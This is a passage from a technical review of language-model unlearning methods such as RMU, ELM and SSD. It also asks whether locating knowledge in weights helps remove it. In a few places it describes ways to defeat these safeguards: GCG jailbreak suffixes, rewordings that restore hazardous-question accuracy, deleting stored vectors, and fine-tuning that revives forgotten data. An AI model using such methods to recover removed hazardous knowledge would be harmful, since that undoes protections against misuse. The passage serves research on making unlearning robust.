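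The third method in the table bears most directly on how RMU works. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, leave the weights alone and change the activations while the model is running. Their system, GUARD-IT, first sorts the forget set into clusters of related texts and stores the average activation of each cluster. When a question arrives, a separate small model compares it with the clusters. If nothing is similar enough, the main model runs as usual. If something is, GUARD-IT takes the stored activation, removes the part it shares with harmless text, and uses what remains, scaled to a typical length, as a vector $\hat v$ to subtract:

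$$h' = \big(h - a\hat v\big)\cdot\frac{\|h\|}{\|h - a\hat v\|}$$

Here $a$ sets the strength of the push, and the fraction at the end restores the activation to its original norm, so the result is a pure rotation. GUARD-IT nevertheless lowers the cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5%, removing 92% of its margin above chance, and lowers MMLU by less than one point.

That limits what one can conclude from Li and colleagues' ablation. Making activations longer can lower a WMDP score, but it can't be the only way if a rotation that preserves their length also works. Both methods give the later layers an activation that no longer matches the text. GUARD-IT does this without changing any weights, and as Turani and colleagues acknowledge, anyone who can delete its stored vectors gets the original model back. Its 26.5% score therefore comes from a model that still has all of its hazardous knowledge.

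## What RMU kept from fact editing and what it dropped

Like ROME and MEMIT, and unlike GUARD-IT, RMU makes a lasting change to a model's weights. It changes much the same part of the model as ROME and MEMIT, but differs from them in almost every aspect of how it chooses what to change and what to put in its place.

| | ROME and MEMIT | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting effect | Changed weights | Changed weights |
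| Layers | One, or a few (3 to 8 in GPT-J) | Three (5 to 7 in Zephyr-7B) |
| Part of the layer | MLP | MLP |
| Protection of other knowledge | Statistics from Wikipedia text | Penalty for changes on Wikipedia text |
| Test of what survives | Neighbouring facts, fluency | MMLU, MT-Bench |
| Choice of layer | Causal tracing | Hyperparameter search |
| What to change | Facts on a list | Whatever a collection of papers or code covers |
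| Target | A new answer | One random activation |
| Calculation | A formula, once gradient descent has found the new value | Gradient descent throughout |
| Attacks in the evaluation | None | Linear probes and GCG |

### A shared calculation

Li and colleagues train only the MLPs "as those encode knowledge in the model". Meng and colleagues drew this conclusion from tracing, and Li and colleagues report no experiment on attention weights to check it. RMU and MEMIT also both edit early layers, though possibly for different reasons. MEMIT edits them because of the tracing results. RMU works there at least partly because activations are still small and the disruption can affect many later layers. A model's virology knowledge might therefore be easiest to disrupt at layer 7 even if it were stored in layer 20.

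The protection of other knowledge is almost the same calculation in both. ROME minimises $\|\hat W K - V\|^2$ over the old keys, and it assumes that the old matrix $W$ is already the least-squares solution. Under that assumption the sum splits in two:

$$\|\hat W K - V\|^2 = \|\hat W K - W K\|^2 + \|W K - V\|^2$$

The last term does not depend on the new matrix, so ROME in effect minimises the squared change in the layer's output on ordinary text. RMU's retain loss is also a squared change in activations on ordinary text. MEMIT is even closer to RMU, because it adds the error on new facts to $\lambda$ times the change on old ones, just as RMU adds its forget loss to $\alpha$ times its retain loss. If RMU trained a single linear matrix, MEMIT's formula would solve the problem in one step, with $cu$ as the value for every hazardous key. RMU can't use the formula because it trains three MLPs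 together, with attention and nonlinear functions in between.

RMU did surprisingly little damage compared with ROME and MEMIT. When Li and colleagues tested fact editors as unlearning methods, ROME and MEMIT ruined a model by pushing 40 questions towards one refusal. RMU pushes every token of thousands of documents towards one vector, yet Zephyr-7B lost only one point on MMLU. Gradient descent through three layers has more freedom than a formula for one matrix, which must help. But hazardous papers also share a vocabulary and a subject that most Wikipedia articles lack, while the 40 questions covered miscellaneous authors and world facts, so a whole domain may be an easier target for this kind of method than a handful of unrelated facts.

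### Searching instead of tracing

Li and colleagues tried layers from the third to the last and kept one that worked. Meng and colleagues had earlier applied ROME at various layers and tokens to confirm what causal tracing had suggested, and found that edits generalised best at layer 18. RMU kept the practice of trying different layers but dropped the hypothesis that Meng and colleagues had used it to confirm.

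The search takes many runs. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) applied RMU to Llama-3 8B and found that most combinations of settings either left the model unaffected or seriously damaged it. *REVS* (2024), which introduces an editing method for sensitive information, used RMU as a baseline for removing Social Security numbers and email addresses. On GPT-J, with the layer fixed at 7, it selected a target size of 1,000 for Social Security numbers and about 0.16 for email addresses. A tracing step would have shortened the search but not replaced it, because tracing doesn't provide the target size.

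RMU's layer search presumably compared candidates by weighing WMDP accuracy against MMLU accuracy. If so, the WMDP questions influenced the choice of layer even though the training never used them. ROME has a milder version of the same problem, since its tracing uses known facts.

Unlike the original ROME and MEMIT experiments, RMU's evaluation includes an adversary, but this was not new to editing research. Patil and colleagues had attacked edited models in 2023. They counted a deletion as a failure if the answer was in a small set of candidates that an attacker could extract, because someone guessing a password usually gets several attempts. They also had the same worry about misuse, and thought a model that could describe how to make a bioweapon was a problem even if it declined to do so.

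### The argument for dropping localization

Li and colleagues never set out a full argument for removing knowledge without finding it first. Their design implies one, with four premises:

1. A domain is not a list of facts, so nobody can specify everything to edit.
2. Many different prompts reach the same knowledge, so changing the answer to one prompt is not enough.
3. Activations at a single layer mark the topic for all these prompts.
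4. Later layers cannot use those activations once training has scrambled them.

If all four hold, a developer can make a whole domain unusable without knowing where the model keeps any of it.

Laboratory procedures plainly can't be reduced to a list of facts. Fact editing can handle many facts, though, and not only by changing the object of a triple. A language model could extract thousands of triples from the same PubMed papers that RMU uses, and MEMIT can edit 10,000 at once. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) used prompts made of a subject and a verb, and *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) traced and edited the relation instead of the subject. But while RMU doesn't need every virology paper, an editing method couldn't remove a domain by removing a sample of its facts. Editing methods are designed to change one fact and leave the others alone, so the unsampled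 facts would remain unless someone gave up this locality, which is part of what makes an edit good.

The variety of prompts is a weaker reason, and arguably supports the opposite conclusion. If a hundred wordings lead to one stored fact, changing that fact deals with all of them, while a method that reacts to hazardous text has to recognise each wording. Patil and colleagues chose to edit weights partly because this ought to defeat any future prompt, but rephrased questions still recovered some deleted answers. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) offers an explanation that leaves room for localization to work. It distinguishes weights that look a fact up from weights that extract the answer later, and finds that editing guided by causal tracing modifies a larger share of the extraction weights. On this view, editors failed to delete facts because tracing led them to the wrong weights. The comparison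 can't show that the paper's own choice of weights is right, because the paper defines that choice as the lookup weights.

There is good evidence that activations can mark a topic regardless of wording. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, took 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions and found a direction in the activations of Vicuna-13B, a chat model, that separated the two. It classified new instructions with over 90% accuracy. Accuracy stayed above 90% when they added a nonsense suffix that got the model to comply with most harmful requests, so the activations still marked requests as harmful even when the model complied. But RMU needs a finer distinction. A layer that marks virology also marks vaccine research, and training on Wikipedia text does little to teach the difference. A request that avoids the usual vocabulary might also go unmarked.

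The claim that later layers cannot use scrambled activations has a proof behind it, for the ideal case. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) introduces a method called PINT, which trains the activations $Z$ on hazardous text to carry no information about the next token $X$. It measures their dependence with a statistic called HSIC, which is close to zero when two quantities are independent. For RMU it proves that

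$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}(Z, X) \le L_k^2 \, d \, \hat p_{\max} \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in an activation, $\hat p_{\max}$ is the frequency of the commonest token in the batch, and $L_k$ is a constant of the statistic. As RMU's forget loss approaches zero, so does the information about the next token. If questions about a person's two parents produced the same activation, for example, the model would have to give both parents the same occupation or give no answer.

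Real training does not reach zero, and the way it falls short matters. The forget loss is the sum of two parts, with $\bar z$ as the average activation:

$$\text{average of } \|z - cu\|^2 = \|\bar z - cu\|^2 + \text{average of } \|z - \bar z\|^2$$

The first part measures how far the average is from the target, and the second how much the activations differ from one another. Hazardous texts become indistinguishable only if the second part falls. Suppose two texts have activations $(1,2)$ and $(3,2)$ and the target is $(6,2)$. The average loss is 17, of which 16 comes from the first part and 1 from the second. Adding $(4,0)$ to both activations reduces the loss by 16 without changing the difference between them. When $c$ is 300, the first part is so large that the loss can fall a lot while much of the detail survives. Later layers may be unable to use that detail because the long shared vector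 swamps it, but it would still be there. The later layers also keep their old weights, and Li and colleagues concede that a method that changes only three layers may obscure knowledge more than remove it.

The argument therefore best supports RMU as a way to stop a model from using its knowledge of a topic. It gives little reason to think that finding that knowledge wouldn't help someone delete it.

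### A baseline that selects weights

One of the three older methods in the WMDP paper does look for the knowledge first. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, built SSD for image classifiers. Their tests included removing one person from a model trained on photographs of 105 celebrities. SSD gives each weight $\theta_i$ an importance score, the diagonal entry of what statisticians call the Fisher information matrix:

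$$I_{D,i} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(D \mid \theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

The score is high if a small change to the weight would greatly change the probability that the model assigns to the data $D$. SSD calculates it once for the whole training set and once for the forget set, which gives $I_{f,i}$. It then leaves a weight alone unless $I_{f,i} > \alpha I_{D,i}$, and multiplies each selected weight by

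$$\beta = \min\left(\frac{\lambda I_{D,i}}{I_{f,i}},\, 1\right)$$

With $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, a weight that scores 50 on the forget set and 2 on the full data passes the threshold, and SSD shrinks it to 4% of its value. SSD leaves a weight that scores 10 and 2 unchanged. The method is fast because it involves no further training.

SSD removed a larger share of Zephyr-7B's general knowledge than of its hazardous biology knowledge. This is good evidence against this particular method, and it fits the view that models store many facts on the same weights. Foster and colleagues had warned that zeroing every weight with any importance to the forget set would badly damage everything else, and SSD uses a threshold to prevent this.

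The result is weak evidence against localization in general. SSD assumes that networks memorise particular examples in specialised weights, separate from the weights that do general work. On this view, a network uses general weights to recognise that a picture contains a person and specialised weights to recognise Jane Smith. Expert virology is much more like recognising a person, because it draws on thousands of papers and on ordinary biology.

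Adapting SSD to language models raised problems too. Foster and colleagues compare the forget set with the full training data. Li and colleagues did not have that data for Zephyr-7B, so they used a retain set instead. A weight that mattered for arithmetic but not for the retain text could then look specialised to hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues also tried some very loose thresholds. At $\alpha = 0.1$, SSD selects a weight even if it is several times more important to the retain set than to the forget set.

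SSD and RMU differ both in which weights they change and in how they change them. SSD shrinks weights, while RMU retrains them towards a target, so either difference could explain the gap in their scores. A fairer test would apply RMU's loss to weights chosen by importance and, separately, to an equal number chosen at random.

### Two accounts of RMU's ancestry

One can read RMU as fact editing extended from single facts to whole domains, or as an activation-steering technique applied to an old problem in privacy. Li and colleagues favour the second reading, naming representation engineering as their inspiration. *Representation Engineering* has 21 authors, ten of whom also worked on WMDP.

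Zou and colleagues proposed studying activations as wholes instead of tracing connections between individual neurons. They argued that finding circuits takes a great deal of manual work, and that networks often survive the removal of entire layers, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation purely in terms of circuits. To find the direction for a concept, they feed a model texts that differ in that concept, record the activations and take the main direction along which pairs of activations differ. One of their methods for using such directions, LoRRA, trains a small add-on to the weights so that the activation on a text $x$ moves to

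$$M_{\text{frozen}}(x) + \alpha\big(M_{\text{frozen}}(x^+) - M_{\text{frozen}}(x^-)\big) + \beta v$$

where $x^+$ and $x^-$ are the same text with opposite instructions, and $v$ is an optional concept direction. With $\beta = 0$ and the difference taken between a novice prompt and an expert prompt, this is nearly the target that CUT used. The main changes were to train on hazardous text, to add a retain loss and to move the training to the MLPs. LoRRA had changed only attention weights, so the MLPs are the one part of the recipe that clearly points back to editing.

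Li and colleagues cite Meng and colleagues twice, but don't credit ROME with any part of RMU's procedure. The first citation is among earlier work on erasing specific samples or facts, which is an odd description of a method that replaces facts. The second is for the idea that a model's representations encode knowledge. Their baselines come from unlearning research and include no fact editor. This is understandable, since someone would have had to write the triples, but it means that the original paper doesn't directly compare RMU with its supposed ancestor. *REVS* made such a comparison on a task suited to fact editors, and had to modify RMU to target single tokens.

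The two families are not entirely separate. Zou and colleagues used steering for the standard task of editing, changing a fact, on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They had the model generate sentences placing the Eiffel Tower in Paris, swapped "Paris" for "Rome", and added the resulting difference to the model's activations. The model then answered that the tower was in Rome and correctly inferred that it was not in the same place as the Louvre. They gave only a few examples and reported no scores.

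The evidence suggests that RMU took its loss from representation engineering, its choice of MLPs from editing, and its division into forget and retain sets from privacy research. Its objective resembles MEMIT's but seems to have arisen independently, because anyone who wants to change some activations and preserve others is likely to write down a sum of two squared errors. RMU isn't a form of editing if unlearning by editing means supplying a refusal as the new answer.

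RMU also dropped the central idea of representation engineering by replacing the novice direction with a random vector. Several later methods use chosen directions again. Dang and colleagues found that a truthfulness direction also works in RMU, though it improved truthfulness less there than in their own method. Chen and colleagues designed SRMU partly because a random direction gives no control over meaning.

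*Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) makes the same criticism. Its method separates directions relevant to the forget topic from irrelevant ones using a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that breaks activations down into features people can often interpret. It then keeps only the part of the random vector that lies among the irrelevant directions. This brings back selection, but of directions in activation space rather than weights. The paper's case against RMU is mainly theoretical, and it describes the random vector's entries as normally distributed, but RMU does not draw them that way.

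### ELM: another route from editing to WMDP

David Bau, one of the creators of ROME, was the senior author of *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024), which applied a different method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), to the same benchmark. Another author, Samuel Marks, had also worked on WMDP. Gandikota and colleagues object that RMU disrupts activations without specifying how the model should behave afterwards. Under ELM, the model should continue the text as a novice would.

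For each hazardous text, the original model calculates the probability of every possible next token $x_t$ three times: with no introduction, with an introduction $c_-$ that attributes the text to an expert, and with an introduction $c_+$ that attributes it to a novice. ELM combines them into a target:

$$P^{\text{erased}}(x_t) \propto P(x_t)\left(\frac{P(x_t \mid c_+)}{P(x_t \mid c_-)}\right)^{\eta}$$

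All three probabilities also depend on the preceding text, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the change. By Bayes' rule, the fraction reflects how much more likely it is, according to the model, that a novice rather than an expert wrote the token. Suppose the model gives a technical term a probability of 0.6 and a vague phrase 0.4. With the expert introduction these become 0.8 and 0.2, and with the novice one 0.3 and 0.7. For $\eta = 1$, the term gets $0.6 \times 0.3/0.8 = 0.225$ and the phrase gets $0.4 \times 0.7/0.2 = 1.4$. After rescaling these values to sum to 1, the probability of the technical term has fallen from 60% to 14%.

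Training moves the model's predictions on hazardous text towards this target and keeps its predictions on other text the same. For smaller models, a further term trains the model on passages generated from the novice-like distribution, so that it still writes fluently when the subject comes up. The training changes only low-rank adapters in early layers. These adapters are weight changes built from two thin matrices, and ROME's rank-one change is the smallest possible case. Gandikota and colleagues cite the ROME paper for the location of knowledge in early to middle layers, and they also found by experiment that adapters worked best in early ones. Their loss draws on earlier work, which Bau also co-wrote, on erasing concepts from image generators. ELM shares its choice of layers and its use of a low-rank change with fact editing, but it doesn't edit individual facts or use ROME's formula.

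Reverse perplexity measures how unlikely the altered model's responses to questions about the erased subject are, according to another model's probabilities. A lower score should mean more fluent text.

| Model | Biology | Cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| with RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 | 7.2 | 24.8 |
| with ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 7.1 | 10.9 |
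| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 | 7.8 | 3.6 |
| with RMU | 46.2 | 31.9 | 56.5 | 7.4 | 3.0 |
| with ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7 | 61.8 | 80.8 | 8.1 | 3.2 |
| with ELM | 33.1 | 27.1 | 78.4 | 7.9 | 4.8 |

On Zephyr-7B, RMU and ELM forget about equally well, but ELM's text is more fluent. On Llama3, ELM forgets far more and does less damage, but RMU is so sensitive to its settings that the gap may partly reflect a poor search for them. ELM's fluency advantage disappears on Llama3, where RMU's text has lower perplexity than ELM's and even the original model's. Repetitive text can have low perplexity too, so perplexity may not be measuring fluency well here.

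RMU and ELM differ more clearly in their activations than in their scores. Both produce abnormal activations on hazardous text in the early layers. With RMU the activation norm stays abnormal through the rest of the model, while with ELM it returns to normal by the middle layers. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that this is why models edited with ELM can still write sentences. When they attacked an ELM model with GCG and asked it about creating a bioweapon, it described a Japanese band instead.

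One of their ablations, relevant to RMU's random vector, replaced the novice-like target with a random one and kept the rest of the training. The cybersecurity score stayed near chance, at 28.7%, but the biology score rose from 29.7% to 57.9%. CUT had also contrasted novice with expert, and Li and colleagues found that the contrast added nothing. A meaningful target seems to matter when training acts on a model's predictions, at least for biology, but hardly matters when training corrupts the activations that produce them.

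ELM has limits also seen in fact editing. It lowers performance on neighbouring subjects, and the model's replies, though fluent, do not always make sense. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) later found that some rewordings of the WMDP biology questions restored part of the lost accuracy.

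## Does locating knowledge help to change or remove it?

RMU and ELM both modify early layers because those layers did best when several were tried. Their designers did not trace the knowledge first, and whether tracing it would have helped depends on three separate claims: that a piece of knowledge sits in identifiable weights, that present methods can find those weights, and that changing those weights works better than changing others. The first claim could be true without the second if no method can find the weights, and the first two could be true without the third if changing other weights works just as well. ROME's success seemed to support all three, since Meng and colleagues traced facts to middle MLP layers and then edited those facts successfully by changing one of the layers.

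### Tracing and editing, fact by fact

Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues asked whether the match between tracing and editing holds for individual facts. If it does, editing layer 6 with ROME should work better for facts that tracing places near that layer than for facts it places elsewhere.

They took a tenth of CounterFact, kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, and traced each one through the MLP layers. For each layer, they restored five neighbouring MLP layers together and recorded the largest share of the lost probability that this recovered at any token. They then used ROME to overwrite each fact at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, and separately at eight other layers from the first to the last.

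Tracing located many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit (Meng and colleagues count from zero and call it 3 to 8). Some were at layers 1 to 3 and others at layers 16 to 20. ROME could still change these facts by editing layer 6. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect at layer 6 and the success of editing it there was −0.13, so edits tended to work slightly worse on facts with a larger tracing effect. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

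Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in ROME's edit success each factor explained. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7%, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so the tracing effect added 0.1 percentage points to what the choice of layer already explained.

This result is partly due to ROME's reliability. Its average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict, and much of the 94.7% presumably reflects that last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning on several editing tasks. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average. This left more for tracing to explain, yet it never accounted for more than another 3.2%. The finding also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second set of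 facts, for paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, and for a localization method that sets activations to zero.

Causal tracing was no more useful for fact erasure, one of the extra tasks, than for writing a false fact, even though the storage location ought to matter most when the editor only has to remove something. Tracing helped noticeably in only one task, which trained the model to give the right answer even when noise hid the subject. That task copies the set-up of causal tracing and has little practical use, and tracing still explained only about 3% more of the variation.

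Hase and colleagues' explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override what five or ten others contribute. They find this surprising because swapping a transformer's layers around badly damages it, which suggests that it matters where information enters the stream. They still credit tracing with showing that the last token of the subject is a good place to edit. In their view, tracing shows which activations carry a fact, but not which weights are best to change.

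Hase and colleagues tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, using short English prompts about simple relations. They defined erasure only as making the true answer less likely. They therefore have strong evidence that tracing doesn't help to suppress a fact, but they did not test whether it helps to delete one permanently.

### Whether the neurons hold facts at all

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) dispute a more basic assumption, that what the MLP weights store is knowledge. They took the method Dai and colleagues had used to find "knowledge neurons" in BERT and applied it to grammar, using 1,000 sentence pairs in which a word such as "those" must agree with its noun, as in "those horses" but not "that horses". They found one neuron shared by "this" and "that" and another shared by "these" and "those". Suppressing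 either neuron shifted the probabilities of singular and plural words, but seldom changed which word was more probable.

As with facts, the small number of neurons partly reflects the method's cut-off. Their split into a singular and a plural group is more informative, and it is as clear as any result for facts. If the same search finds neurons for both "Seattle" and the plural, it can't be picking out a special store of facts.

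Niu and colleagues also gave ROME two new tests, and it failed both. An edit that makes the model answer "Rome" when asked for the capital of Canada should also make it answer "Canada" when asked which country Rome is the capital of. An edit that changes who treats a toothache should also change who treats tooth pain. The researchers conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", or associations between particular wordings, and that the field should pay more attention to the rest of the network.

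That conclusion goes somewhat further than the tests support. A model might store a fact separately for each direction, as Meng and colleagues had already suspected, and an editor that changed only one copy would fail in this way. The results are strong evidence against the idea that a few MLP neurons hold everything a model knows about a fact, but weaker evidence against the idea that the fact is somewhere in the weights, perhaps in several places. Either way, this is a problem for removal, because an editor could find exactly the right weights for one wording and leave the weights for other wordings untouched.

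### Removal that is meant to last

Better localization might still help with removal if causal tracing had identified the wrong parts of the model. *Mechanistic Unlearning* argues this by distinguishing lookup weights from extraction weights. For a dataset linking 1,567 athletes to their sports, the researchers found the lookup layers by training simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer. The model was presumably adding the information at the layers where accuracy rose steeply. CounterFact has too many different answers for such classifiers, so for that dataset the researchers first found the parts of the model that write the answer directly to the output, then the MLPs that feed those parts.

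They fine-tuned only the selected lookup weights in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. For comparison, they also trained the whole model, and equal numbers of weights chosen by causal tracing or at random. They then tested for the old facts with multiple-choice questions, and retrained each model on half of the altered facts to see whether the other half came back. When the target was 16 or 64 athletes, training the lookup weights gave the most robust results. Causal tracing often did no better than training the whole model, which agrees with Hase and colleagues.

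When the target was every athlete in one sport, most choices of where to edit performed about equally on at least some of the tests. This task is the closest to removing a whole domain, so the advantage of editing the lookup layers may shrink where it would be most useful. Finding those layers also took manual analysis for each dataset, and it is not obvious how to do the same for a laboratory procedure.

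Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) provide more support in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*. They collected hundreds of value vectors in MLP layers that each encode a recognisable concept. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and instead mostly stopped the model from using them. Directly deleting the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models harder to attack. However, the collection includes only concepts that have such a vector, so it doesn't show how many lack one. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, also report that a better way of choosing which weights to modify improved the balance between forgetting and accuracy with various unlearning algorithms. Poor localizers may therefore explain some of the earlier failures.

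Another concern is that the components a task relies on may change as soon as training begins. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B on a range of tasks and repeatedly identified the components each task relied on. The set kept changing, even for a task on which the model had been more than 85% accurate from the start. But attention components changed far more than MLP components, so this concern is weaker for stored facts than for skills. The paper suggests that the relative stability of the MLP components is why localized editing and unlearning appear to work.

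### Planting knowledge to know where it is

These studies share a weakness, which is that nobody knows where an ordinary model really stores a fact. When localized unlearning fails, the fact may have been located wrongly, or knowing its location may not help to remove it. Three papers avoid this problem by putting knowledge into weights that the researchers choose.

*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) first tested three published localizers. The model had to forget a tenth of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, and unlearning could change only 10% of its MLP value vectors. Choosing that 10% with any of the three localizers gave worse results than choosing it at random, on both Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. This is evidence against these localizers, but it does not yet show that localization itself is unhelpful.

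So they planted the knowledge. They fine-tuned a model on the retain set, then trained it on the forget set while letting only a randomly chosen 10% of the value vectors change. Everything the model learned about those authors was therefore in a known place. They then ran unlearning twice, once on the true region and once on a different 10% of the same size. Their main measure follows a model through unlearning and calculates the area under a curve of retention against forgetting, so a higher number means a better trade-off:

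| Method | Llama: other region | Llama: true region | OLMo: other region | OLMo: true region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA (a form of gradient ascent) | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

Knowing the true location made no detectable difference to any method, including RMU. Five runs per setting can't rule out a small benefit, but the largest gap in the table is 0.007, and scores varied more than that between runs.

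One possible explanation is that these losses act on outputs or activations and give the weights no definite target. Lee and colleagues therefore tried training each MLP layer to match the outputs of the model that had never seen the forget set. Training the wrong region reproduced those outputs about as well as training the right one. They conclude that effective unlearning doesn't require changing a particular set of weights. They acknowledge that planting knowledge by freezing the rest of the model is artificial, and that they looked only at MLPs. They also measured forgetting during unlearning and did not try to recover the knowledge afterward.

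In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) divided 1,200 profiles of invented people into six groups, three to be forgotten and three to be kept. The profiles included email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licences. The researchers then continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of profiles and ordinary text. Ordinary text could change every weight, but text about a group could change only that group's own 5% of the weights, which were scattered at random through most of the model.

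Because they knew which weights held the forget profiles, they could measure how precisely an unlearning method targeted those weights. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight shows a stronger sign of targeted change than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. A method that changes weights indiscriminately gets 0.5 and a perfectly precise one gets 1. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO (a simplified form of negative preference optimisation), scored 0.515. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which try to locate knowledge before changing it, did no better.

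For comparison, Boglioni and colleagues built an "oracle" that applied gradient difference, one of the simplest unlearning methods, only to the weights that held the forget profiles. Its high precision (0.915) was expected, because the researchers specified which weights to change. But it also suppressed the addresses slightly better than SimNPO and did less damage to the model's general abilities.

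They then fine-tuned each model on a small set of other profiles and prompted it 200 times for each of 100 forgotten profiles. The models treated with AlphaEdit and MemFlex revealed large parts of the forget set, the SimNPO model revealed less, and the oracle revealed the least. For phone and licence numbers, though, the SimNPO model revealed as little as the oracle, so precision isn't the only way to make forgetting last.

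The test puts existing methods at somewhat of a disadvantage. A real model is unlikely to scatter a person's details over a random 5% of its weights, and a method that edits whole matrices could hardly match such a pattern even if it chose the right layers. The oracle also benefits because the profiles to keep were in entirely separate weights, which makes them unusually easy to preserve.

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They planted invented facts in either Qwen2.5-7B's own weights or a low-rank adapter attached to the model. Their localizer distinguished the two locations very well, scoring 0.981 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1 and ordering 17 of 18 matched pairs correctly.

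They then unlearned each of 36 facts twice, once by training the model's own weights and once by training an adapter. Both runs used the same loss, the same data and about 6 million trainable weights, and the score was the gain in forgetting minus the damage to everything else. The adapter scored higher for 35 of the 36 facts. The better place to unlearn a fact matched the place where it was stored in only 17 cases.

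The result of 17 out of 36 follows almost automatically from the adapter's success, so it doesn't show that storage is misleading. If half of the facts were in the adapter and half in the model's own weights, as the 18 pairs suggest, then always unlearning a fact where it is stored would be right for nearly every fact in the adapter and wrong for nearly every fact in the model's own weights. The experiment shows that the adapter was much easier to use for unlearning than the model's own weights, wherever the facts were stored. Hase and colleagues had found the same pattern with layers, some of which are better to edit than others regardless of the fact.

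### Why both results can hold

Boglioni et al. and Qian et al. judge unlearning at different times. The adapter won on a score taken immediately after unlearning. LACUNA's results are consistent with this on a similar measure, since SimNPO suppressed the email addresses nearly as well as the oracle despite having hardly any precision. The oracle's clearest advantage came later, when further training brought some of the addresses back.

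Suppose, for example, that some weights add 5 to the evidence for an email address. Unlearning can reduce that 5 to 0, or it can train other weights to add −5. The model's answers are the same in both cases. If later fine-tuning on something else removes half of what unlearning added, the −5 in the second model becomes −2.5 and half of the evidence for the address returns, while none returns in the first model because the original 5 is gone. An adapter could win Qian and colleagues' comparison by cancelling a fact that the model's own weights still hold.

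On this account, location matters little for changing an answer but a good deal for deleting the knowledge behind it. The account fits the results but remains untested. Qian and colleagues did not try to recover the facts, and they name stronger attacks as future work. The oracle in LACUNA differed from SimNPO in both loss and location, so its durability can't be attributed to location alone. Lee and colleagues had the right control, applying the same loss to the true region and to another of equal size. Repeating their experiment with an attack at the end would do much to settle the question.

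Qian and colleagues draw a practical lesson, which is to choose weights by what changing them would do instead of by what they store. For each group of weights $g$, their score estimates the effect of one small step of the actual unlearning loss:

$$s(g) = \frac{e_F - \max(e_R,\, e_P,\, 0)}{|e_N| + \epsilon}$$

Here $e_F$ is the predicted forgetting, $e_R$ and $e_P$ are the predicted damage to the retain set and to other protected behaviour, $e_N$ is the effect on unrelated text, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A group with $e_F = 4$, $e_R = 1$, $e_P = 0$ and $e_N = 1$ scores about 3. A group with $e_F = 6$, $e_R = 5$ and the same $e_P$ and $e_N$ scores about 1, although changing it is predicted to cause more forgetting.

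The results are mixed. On questions about invented authors, the full method, which can also revise its choice of weights during training, beat a random choice by only 0.005 with negative preference optimisation and 0.007 with SimNPO. A random choice beat seven of the nine other selection methods, much as Lee and colleagues had found. On LACUNA, a random choice came ninth of ten with one loss and last with the other. The choice of weights must matter there for some reason other than finding the planted weights, because the methods selected whole columns of a matrix, and scattering the planted weights at random gives every column about the same share of them.

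How well a selection method performs depends on the unlearning loss used with it. One method ranked first with negative preference optimisation but eighth with SimNPO. With gradient difference, five existing methods did better on average than Qian and colleagues' own method.

### Choosing the location before training

If durable deletion requires knowing where the knowledge is, and nobody can reliably find it in a finished model, a developer can decide the location in advance. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the technique that LACUNA later used to plant its profiles. Training works out each weight's share of the error by passing derivatives backwards through the network, from the loss $L$ to the earlier parts. Gradient routing multiplies them on the way by a factor $\alpha$ that depends on the training text $z$:

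$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z)}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{(v,u)}(z)\,\frac{\tilde\partial L(z)}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u(z)}{\partial v}$$

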